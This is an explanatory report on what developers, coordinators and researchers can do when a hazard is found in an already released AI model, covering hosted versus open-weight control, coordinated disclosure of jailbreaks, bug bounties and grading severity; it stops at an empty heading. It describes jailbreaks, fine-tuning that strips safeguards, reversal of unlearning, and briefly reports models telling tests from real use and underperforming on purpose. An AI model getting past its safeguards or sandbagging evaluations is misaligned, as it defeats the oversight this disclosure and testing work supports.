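# What can be done about already released AI models when a new hazard is discovered

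## How models are released and how new hazards come to light

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. After a company releases a model, people sometimes discover a danger that its developer did not foresee. As with a newly found security flaw in other software, many people already use the product and some depend on it. The developer has to check whether the danger is real, judge how serious it is and decide whether to restrict, repair or withdraw the model. Meanwhile, others may need to protect likely victims and warn businesses that have built on the model. How much of this anyone can do depends largely on whose computers hold the model.

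### What a released model consists of

The core of a model is its weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that governments commissioned, explains that a model passes information through layers of connected nodes, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts billions or even trillions of these numbers to improve the model's outputs. Nobody writes the model's abilities by hand, and researchers often cannot trace which part of the model produces a given behaviour. A developer who learns of a dangerous ability therefore cannot remove it by deleting a faulty line of code.

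A safeguard is a measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Some safeguards are part of the model's weights, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Others are separate from the model, such as safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they rate as harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains the classifiers for its model Fable 5 to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign. A ban on all such requests would block legitimate work, since a company that scans its own code for weaknesses asks for much the same help as an attacker. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic also listed access controls, later review of traffic, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and a procedure for responding quickly to new attacks.

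People use the model through an interface, such as a chat application or an API (application programming interface), a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another. Many products add a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for working through long tasks. A developer that hosts its own model can change any of these outer parts without retraining the weights.

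### Who keeps control under each form of release

A developer runs its own application, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, so it can monitor conversations, suspend accounts, and replace the model or switch it off. Users have no copy of the model.

When a model is offered through an API, its developer keeps control of the weights and can still change, monitor or stop the model. But people use it through another business, the downstream developer, which may have built a customer-service chatbot or a medical note-taker on it. The model's developer receives the requests, often without knowing who sent them, while the downstream developer knows its own users and can suspend them or close its product. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*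 that researchers have used fine-tuning through APIs to weaken safeguards. The developer can still end access to the altered version.

A developer may also let a cloud company run the model for that company's customers. The cloud company controls the machines, so it can stop the service at once. The contract and the technical arrangement between the two determine what the developer can see or change by itself. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for responding to dangers that surface after release, advises developers to keep control over access and to take particular care where partners have access to the weights. Any repair has to be applied at each additional host. All of these arrangements count as hosted models because somebody identifiable can change the model or end access to it.

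An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has no such controller. Anyone can download the weights and run them on their own or rented machines, where the developer does not see the requests. Users can disable any filter that came with the download, and those with some skill can train away the refusals. A platform such as Hugging Face, where developers post models for download, can take a page down, but existing copies stay in use. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update of the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

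One model can be available in several of these forms. For instance, the Chinese company Z.AI also offers its open-weight model GLM 5.1 as a paid service on its own machines. If the company restricted that service, every downloaded copy would still work. The form of release that leaves the least control therefore limits what a response to a dangerous model can achieve.

### Where new hazards come from

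A single bad answer rarely justifies restricting a model. This report is concerned with hazard classes, which are kinds of danger that affect many prompts, uses or models. O'Brien and colleagues trace such dangers to risks that assessment before release missed and risks that arise when somebody improves the performance of a model already in use. It is useful to divide the missed risks further into ways around the safeguards and dangerous abilities, because the remedies differ.

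A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that it gives a harmful answer it was already able to produce. A method that works for one forbidden request often works for others, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of them. Bengio and colleagues list several families of jailbreaks that have led models to answer requests they would normally refuse, including for bomb-making instructions. Many leading models now resist most of those methods, but people keep finding new ones.

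A dangerous ability can also go unnoticed without any trick. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with strong cybersecurity abilities. It limited access and formed a consortium of technology companies to use the model to find and patch security flaws in critical software. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, then reported that small open-weight models, which anyone could download, recovered much of the same analysis when testers gave them the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This result is much weaker evidence than it first appears. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the models received very detailed context, including which parts of the code to look at and a description of the flaw. Recognising a flaw under those conditions is far easier than finding it in a large program. Fort's company, AISLE, is also a security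 vendor with an interest in the result. Even so, models already in circulation had more cybersecurity skill than many people had assumed.

Elicitation means any method of drawing out abilities that a model already has, such as better prompting, tools or further training. A new method can suddenly make an old model more capable. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a harness, built by the security researcher Niels Provos, that guides a model through a long search for software flaws. With it, existing models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1, found previously unknown flaws in widely used programs without any change to their weights. There is no sharp line between this case and an unnoticed ability, but in practice careful testers could have found the unnoticed ability with the methods available at the time, while they could not have tested with a method that did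 not exist yet.

### Why testing before release cannot exclude them

Testers can try only a tiny share of the prompts that the public will write. Developers train models to withstand attacks, but they need examples of an attack to train against it, and by then attackers have moved on to new ones. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That rate had been falling, and it is only a rough guide because it came from developers' own figures for one type of attack. If attempts were independent, which is a simplification, attackers with fifty attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Once an attacker publishes a working method, others can use it without having to find their own.

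Tests also miss dangerous abilities for other reasons. General-purpose models have so many uses that no test suite covers them all, and some tests would themselves require dangerous work, for example on weapons. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and have, in experiments, performed below their true level. Even when a model performs at its true level, its score may be a poor guide to what happens in practice. In one study they cite, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable versions. O'Brien and colleagues add that some dangers take time to develop or appear only when a model interacts with other systems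 and organisations.

Elicitation is a problem because a test measures the model together with the tools and computing budget that the testers gave it. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran AI agents on cybersecurity tasks and varied how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, each agent could use. They then estimated how long a task could take a skilled human before the agent's chance of success fell below 80%. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened that time from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The researchers also found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time the task takes a human. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for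 safety.

If a model's performance is still rising when the evaluation budget runs out, its score is only a lower bound on what it can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used larger budgets but a single simple scaffold, describes its results as lower bounds. If prices fall, a small criminal group may later be able to afford an amount of compute that only a government institute can afford this year.

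The scaffold can make as much difference as the budget. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on the same general-assistant tasks under three scaffolds. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and 14 points when they were counted as failures. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results contradicted this. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models build harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The best harness raised its average score on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs from 0.49 to 0.91. These tests involve nothing dangerous, and much of the gain came from ordinary code that took over work the model did badly. The gain is still relevant to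 assessing a hazard, because an attacker can use the code and the model together.

It is less clear how much more an old model can be made to do. In earlier tests, AISI found that larger budgets raised the cyber capabilities of older models, but by less than those of newer ones. Qian and colleagues, by contrast, saw the larger gain in the weaker of their two target models. The two results come from different methods and tasks, and a developer cannot assume from either that a model that passed its tests a year ago is still as limited as it looked then.

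### How the source of a hazard shapes the response

Responding to a new jailbreak is a fairly narrow job for the developer of a hosted model, who can train a classifier to catch that family of prompts before they reach the model. Most users will notice nothing unless the classifier also blocks harmless requests (false positives). However, the model still has the ability that the jailbreak exposed, and another jailbreak may expose it again.

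When the hazard is the ability itself, blocking one way of accessing it is not enough. Training a model to refuse does not erase what it knows, and Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Researchers have tried to suppress dangerous knowledge by further training, a technique called unlearning, but the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues reports that others have reversed it by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. A company that hosts its model can keep blocking access to the ability for as long as the service runs, but it cannot enforce those safeguards on weights that people have downloaded.

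A new elicitation method poses a further difficulty because the developer does not control it. The method may be a published paper or a free program. A host can limit computing budgets or tool use on its own service, but it cannot withdraw the method, which may also work on competitors' models. Provos, for example, switched from Anthropic's models to GLM 5.1 without changing the rest of the workflow. In that case, one developer's fix does little to protect the public unless other developers also learn of the problem.

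O'Brien and colleagues sort the measures available for hosted models into limits on users, frequency of access, features and uses, with shutdown as the last resort. They regard such restrictions as largely unenforceable for open models. The table below lists these measures, along with repairs and warnings, for each form of release and shows who can carry them out.

| Response | Developer's own app | API | Third-party cloud | Downloadable weights |
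|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend dangerous users | Developer | Developer or downstream developer | Cloud provider | Nobody |
| Limit requests or computing budget | Developer | Developer | Cloud provider, or developer if the contract allows | Nobody |
| Add or update a safety classifier | Developer | Developer; downstream developer for its own product | Developer and cloud provider together | Each holder, if willing |
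| Switch off a feature or forbid a use | Developer | Developer or downstream developer | Cloud provider, or developer if the contract allows | Developer, through licence terms only |
| Patch the weights | Developer | Developer | Developer, once the provider installs the new version | Developer, for new downloads; old copies remain |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Developer | Developer | Cloud provider, with the developer | Each holder, if willing |
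| Withdraw the model | Developer | Developer | Cloud provider, or developer if the contract allows | Hosting platform, for its own page only |
| Warn users and protect likely targets | Developer, authorities | Developer, downstream developer, authorities | Developer, cloud provider, authorities | Developer, hosting platform, authorities |

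## Reporting the flaw and deciding when to make it public

These responses can start only after someone who can act learns of the hazard. The finder is often an outsider, such as an academic or a customer, who has to decide whom to tell, how much detail to give and when the public should know. Security researchers long ago adopted coordinated disclosure for flaws in ordinary software. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and the public learns of it after an agreed delay, called the embargo. Much of this procedure also works for AI models, but it assumes that a fix will arrive and end the problem, which is not true of some AI hazards.

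### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser that would let an attacker read users' passwords. The researcher sends a private report to the vendor, the company that makes the browser, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks it and writes a patch. Both sides keep the flaw secret in the meantime. Once users can install the patch, or a deadline passes without one, the researcher or the vendor publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and explains how users can protect themselves.

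The deadline, commonly 90 days, stops a vendor from leaving a report unaddressed indefinitely. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, described it as an incentive for vendors to get better at fixing flaws, and cited one vendor whose response time had improved by 40%. That figure covers only one vendor and comes from the team that sets the deadline. An embargo also leaves users unaware that they are at risk. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes a short notice within about a week of each report (Willis, 2025). The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details.

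Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter because of AI. In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Attackers who use language models are more likely to find the same flaw before it is published, and they can work out almost at once what a patch repairs. Project Zero therefore dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a patch. It is shortening the deadline gradually because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose flaws they could not yet fix in time, and that some vendors might stop trying.

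Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own 90-day deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic, too, expects that if one model can find a flaw, another soon will. Unlike Project Zero, it will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. These deadlines apply to flaws that Anthropic discovers in other people's software. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, outsiders' reports to the company generally fall under a separate policy, so someone who finds a jailbreak of Claude cannot assume the 30-day deadline applies.

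### When many companies share a flaw

A private report to one vendor is not enough when several vendors' products contain the same flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University handles many such cases. It still follows the rule that Menke (2000) reported in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, and publishes flaws after 45 days even if no patch exists.

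A finder who wants help submits a report to CERT/CC, which checks it and may decline the case, for instance because the flaw is minor or staff are short of time. If CERT/CC accepts, it contacts the vendors and sets a publication date, typically 45 days after its first attempt to reach them. It helps them develop and test a patch and, where possible, arranges for businesses that build on the flawed product to receive the patch privately before publication. The vendors and the finder see a draft of the advisory a week or two before it is published. If a vendor never answers, CERT/CC tries to warn the businesses downstream, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes. The finder can publish independently at any time.

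CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows early warnings to other people who can help solve the problem and to operators of critical infrastructure that may be at risk. Active exploitation usually moves the publication date earlier, and a flaw that requires a change to a technical standard moves it later. CERT/CC defends publishing unpatched flaws because, in its experience, finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel forced to do so on their own to make the vendor act.

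In spring 2025, CERT/CC applied this process to two jailbreaks that worked, with almost identical wording, on AI services from several companies. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025) lists eight services affected by one of them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published the advisory on 25 April. This gave the first five companies 50 days to respond and X 17. The advisory says affected vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek. It lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected", even though the company accepted that the finding was a jailbreak. It lists the other six companies as "Unknown", so readers cannot tell which services were still vulnerable when it was published.

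### How AI models differ from other software

When programs from two companies have the same flaw, it is usually because they share code or follow the same standard, but the same jailbreak can work on two companies' AI models without any shared code, probably because the developers train them in similar ways. Longpre and Appel note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that such flaws make it riskier to disclose anything before the fixes are ready. If one developer responds in a week and announces it, attackers can try the same jailbreak on the other developers' models. For this reason, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) classes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

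It is also harder to establish that a jailbreak no longer works. A developer may block the reported prompts while variations on them still get through, so an embargo that lasts until the fix is complete might never end. Silvanovich reports a similar difficulty with software flaws at Project Zero, which often had to write to vendors several times before they agreed on whether a flaw was gone, particularly when the code ran on machines that outsiders could not inspect. Project Zero will still track fixes, but the publication date no longer depends on them. Jailbreaks of hosted models need a fixed publication date for the same reason.

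A third difference concerns what the finder publishes. Attackers have traditionally had to write working code to exploit a flaw described in a software advisory, whereas anyone can copy a prompt. A developer that hosts its model can update the safeguards for all its users at once, and users do not need the prompt to protect themselves. An advisory on a hosted model can therefore appear fairly soon and leave the prompt out. Without the prompt, other researchers cannot check whether the fix works, so the finder or the developer should share it privately with a few who can.

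### Which companies accept reports of jailbreaks

Before an embargo can begin, the finder needs somewhere to send the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with AI products, up to August 2025. It found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Eleven mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports about them. The study's 27% figure for jailbreaks is therefore a share of eleven companies. The same three companies make up 6% of the 48 that mention AI flaws and about 1% of the whole sample.

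A company may act on a report even if its policy does not mention AI. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched AI flaws that its policy does not cover. Companies that develop models were less likely than others to lack a reporting channel, and only 8% of them had none. Piao and colleagues found that companies were generally most willing to accept reports of AI flaws that resemble traditional ones, such as unauthorised access to data.

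Companies that exclude jailbreaks give several reasons. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may not be feasible to fix completely. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that it can fix directly, and Meta pointed to results that testers cannot consistently reproduce. Google's point about the session is reasonable when a user coaxes a chatbot into swearing, but not when the user gets weapons instructions or help with hacking, which could harm other people.

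Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or had no programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. The two suspect that fear of liability contributes to such silence. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they know these channels at first hand but also have an interest in better access for outside testers.

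Google says disclosure programmes do not suit jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It directs people to the reporting tools in its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement and had nowhere to describe the method that had produced it. They also dispute that every fix takes a long time, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. Such defences block the prompts, but the model keeps the underlying ability. Google's argument is at most a reason not to pay for each jailbreak, since its engineers would need to know the method even for a long-term remedy.

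In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre broadly welcomed reporting programmes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They warned that sorting and managing reports could be costly, and advised developers to deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports of new ones. They left open how companies should handle attacks that work on several models.

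### Non-disclosure agreements and the case for secrecy

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. In one programme, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

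Researchers must apply to join a bounty of this kind and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements have no end date. The company can therefore keep a finding secret permanently, which an ordinary embargo would not allow. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless the company expressly consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a competitor whose model is vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

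The company that receives the report also decides how serious the flaw is, often using unpublished criteria. It has some reason to understate how serious a finding is, because developers like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They also suggest that the agreements are driving good researchers away, but their evidence is thin, mostly comments on an internet forum.

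There is a strong case for secrecy about biological and chemical risks. When a researcher publishes a software flaw, defenders can use it to repair their systems. The public can do very little with a prompt that yields instructions for a weapon, but an attacker can use it immediately, and nobody can recall the instructions afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful outputs should stay confidential. They would let researchers inform governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

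This narrower agreement seems to keep most of the benefit of secrecy. Each additional recipient adds some risk of a leak, but a developer that doesn't know about the jailbreak will leave its model open to it. Secrecy also offers less protection if attackers can find the same jailbreak themselves. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

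Anthropic runs a much more open channel for cyber jailbreaks, which it set up after the US government's intervention in June 2026 led to the temporary withdrawal of Fable 5. The channel takes reports through HackerOne, a platform that handles bug reports for many companies. The table compares its terms with those of the weapons bounty, largely as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them.

| | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
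|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Anyone | Accepted applicants |
| Non-disclosure agreement | No | Yes |
| Payment | None | Bounty |
| Telling other affected developers | Expressly allowed | Unclear |
| Publication | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on Anthropic, which had to show after the withdrawal that it could handle cyber jailbreaks credibly. The kind of information involved could also explain it, since cyber defenders benefit from knowing about weaknesses, and Anthropic already allowed people who reported ordinary security flaws to publish them if they coordinated the timing. This would justify stricter rules for biological prompts, but it does not explain why the company keeps control over a finding after it has fixed the problem.

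It also doesn't explain why people outside the bounty have so few options. HackerOne's 2024 *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gave an email address where anyone could report a safety concern about Anthropic's models. But in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's experience with developers, getting a serious report to the right team often took personal contacts.

### Getting one report to every affected developer

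Even when a company has a good reporting channel, the reports reach only that company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields in one OpenAI programme to 53 in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Someone whose jailbreak works on a dozen companies' models may therefore have to report it a dozen times, which *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates can take a day or more.

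FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a free web form developed with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. The person who found the flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine which questions follow. Of up to 30 fields, only six are compulsory. The program turns the answers into a standard machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the models named. The finder then chooses who receives it. If the case involves child sexual abuse material, the site refers the finder to the authorities and does not accept a report, because possessing the evidence can itself be a crime.

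So far FLARE-AI is more a demonstration than a working service. When it was released on 1 July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu and colleagues. CERT/CC has built one of the connections, and according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can enter VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC works with vendors. CERT/CC staff then decide whether to coordinate a response. In its *General Policy Questions*, CERT/CC promises users of the platform a reply within three days, but vendors must open an account to see the reports. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

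Developers can also inform each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has brokered an agreement to share information among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to exchange data on jailbreaks and defences routinely, and to publish how much they use the agreement, because outsiders currently cannot tell. Developers outside the Forum would still need someone else to warn them.

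More ambitious proposals would create a central body for the whole industry. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors summarised by Longpre and Appel, proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center. The Center would send each report to everyone involved in fixing the flaw, from the developer to application makers, and set a suitable embargo for sensitive cases. The paper also recommends that developers offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

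The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade the findings by a common standard and notify all affected developers and governments at the same time. Developers would fund the rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish how long each developer takes to fix its models. They based the proposal on CERT/CC, but CERT/CC's advisory in the 2025 jailbreak case carried no statement from six of the seven companies it listed. A clearinghouse would therefore probably need developers to commit in advance to responding. It would also have to protect its collection of working jailbreaks. FLARE-AI does not have this problem because it does not store reports centrally.

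### Reporting a hazard in a model that people have already downloaded

A deadline can push the developer of an open-weight model to repair the next version, but it cannot fix the copies that people already have. Reporting the hazard is still worthwhile because others can reduce the harm. Longpre and Appel include model hubs, hosting services and government agencies among the recipients of a flaw report, and these recipients become more important when the developer's options are limited.

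If a researcher discovers that a small amount of fine-tuning makes a popular open-weight model good at attacking the control systems of water plants, the report should identify the exact version of the weights and state what the method requires, including any tools and computing budget. It should also record how often the method works and which other models the researcher has tried. A developer or a government tester needs all of this to reproduce the result, but most other recipients do not.

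| Recipient | What the finder sends | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Full report | Reproduce the hazard, protect its own hosted version, change future releases |
| CERT/CC or a government institute such as AISI | Full report | Confirm the hazard independently and reach people the finder does not know |
| Companies that offer the model as a service | The method, through the developer or coordinator | Test and restrict their own service |
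| Developers of similar models | The method, through the developer or coordinator | Test their own models before and after release |
| Platform that hosts the download | Affected versions, kind of hazard, proof that someone has confirmed it | Add a warning, look for modified copies, decide whether to keep the page up |
| Water companies and their equipment suppliers | What an attacker could now do and which systems are at risk | Strengthen their defences |
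| The public | Affected versions, kind of hazard, protective steps | Stop using or distributing the model, press for action |

The embargo here gives hosts and likely targets time to prepare, so its length should depend on how quickly they can act. The closest precedent in software security is a hardware flaw, which a vendor often cannot fully fix in machines already sold. Project Zero made exceptions to its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, and Silvanovich expects to make such exceptions again. The finder should still set an end date at the start, since recipients may otherwise delay. If attackers are already using the method, the warning to the water companies should go out at once. Anthropic allows only seven days for software flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

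On the agreed date, the finder can publish a notice similar to those Project Zero began issuing in 2025, but that also lists protective steps. The notice should leave out the fine-tuning method, perhaps permanently, because the method will keep working on every existing copy. Readers will then have to take the claim partly on trust, so confirmation by CERT/CC or a government institute is especially valuable. If the method is already public, withholding it achieves little, and the finder should concentrate on reaching the people at risk.

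Someone who finds a biological hazard should notify fewer parties, since there may be no equivalent of the water companies. Few of those parties need to see what the model produced, so the finder could send the harmful output only to a government body with the right expertise and give the developer a redacted version first, as Barton-Cooper did with xAI.

The developer may not reply. When a software maintainer does not respond to a report, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days. Someone who finds a hazard in an open-weight model should contact a coordinator on the first day, because most of the people who can still act on the existing copies don't work for the developer.

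## Confirming the hazard and grading its severity

A developer that receives a report of a new hazard has to find out whether it is real and how serious it is. Acting on a false alarm can deprive many businesses of a model they depend on, while dismissing a real hazard lets attackers keep exploiting it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from a Washington think tank, recommends that US agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, test it on models across the industry and then grade it. A developer can follow the same steps in the same order. It should also compare what the jailbreak makes possible with what attackers can already do without it, and search its records for signs that anyone has used it.

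### Reproducing the finding

The tester starts with the same version of the model, the same settings and the same tools that the finder used. If the jailbreak fails, the finder may still have been right, because the developer of a hosted model may have changed a classifier in the meantime. Language models also normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. A vague report makes this hard to check, and Anthropic pays nothing in its general security bounty for a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem.

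The tester therefore repeats the prompt many times and records how often it works. After 100 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Even a low rate matters, because attackers can automate their attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how likely one jailbreak attempt is to get help with chemical weapons. In reports from November 2026, the figure was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If we make the simplifying assumption that attempts are independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would succeed at least once about 95% of the time against Gemini and about half the time against Astra.

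An apparent success may also be worthless, because a model can stop refusing and still get the content wrong. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and checked every apparent success with a second, independent judgement. Automated judging can handle such numbers but has limits. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring method of a bug bounty programme for AI flaws, checks an answer for expected elements. A jailbreak passes its anthrax test with a score of at least 70%. A high score is evidence that the model covered the right topics, but the instructions may still not work or may add nothing to what is in a textbook. An expert has to read them, and in biology nobody can safely test them.

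### Testing variants and other models

One working prompt is little evidence of how much a jailbreak unlocks, so the tester varies the request, the wording and the length of the conversation to find out where the jailbreak stops working. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests that are probably harmless but blocked by the classifiers as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

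CNAS also wants graders to record depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Testers at AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agentic tasks within days. A grade based on the first day's evidence may therefore soon be too low.

Testing variants by hand is slow, and developers are starting to automate it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system the company built to attack its own safeguards. Anthropic compared the system's findings with the results of bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was to match or exceed the combined findings of all the bounty participants, and in October the company declared the goal met. This was the company's own judgement,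 and the comparison covered only one kind of hazard.

The tester should then try the jailbreak on other models, starting with earlier and later versions from the same developer. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also reports that attackers with little skill got past the newer model's safeguards in 98 to 100% of cases, depending on the domain. Developers can learn from such a result that a fix never reached the next release, or that nobody made one.

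### Comparing the result with existing tools

The tester also needs to establish a baseline, which is what an attacker could have achieved without the jailbreak. The tester gives the same task to weaker models and ordinary tools, such as programs that scan software for known flaws, and checks whether they reach the same result. If they do, restricting the reported model does little to limit attackers.

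Anthropic relied on this comparison when it reviewed the Amazon report that had led to Fable 5's withdrawal. According to Anthropic, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

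This is good evidence that the jailbreak added little, but the announcement omits success rates and how much help the weaker models received. Testers may have pointed them to the right piece of code, as in Fort's test of small models. For a fair comparison, every model should get the same information, tools and computing budget. A weaker model should count only if attackers can get the answer from it, either because it has no effective safeguards or because a known jailbreak works on it.

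Anyone testing an open-weight model has to assume that attackers will train it further. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level for biological risk. OpenAI ran this experiment in August 2025 to assess the release of gpt-oss, but testers could repeat it whenever a better training method appears.

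These comparisons measure what models produce, which only indirectly indicates how much the models help people. A trial could give some participants the jailbroken model and others only ordinary tools, and compare their work. Such trials take time to organise, so a developer usually has to assign an initial severity grade without one.

### Searching the logs for past use

The developer of a hosted model can also check whether anyone has already used the jailbreak. It can search stored requests for the reported prompt and its variants, or run a newly trained classifier over old traffic. It then has to separate attackers from researchers, since the matches will include the finder's own tests.

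If the search finds nothing, attackers may still have used the method. The developer may have deleted old requests, a cloud company may hold the relevant records, or a variant may look nothing like the reported prompt. Nobody has a central record of what people do with downloaded weights. If the search does find attackers, the developer should act before finishing the other tests.

### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

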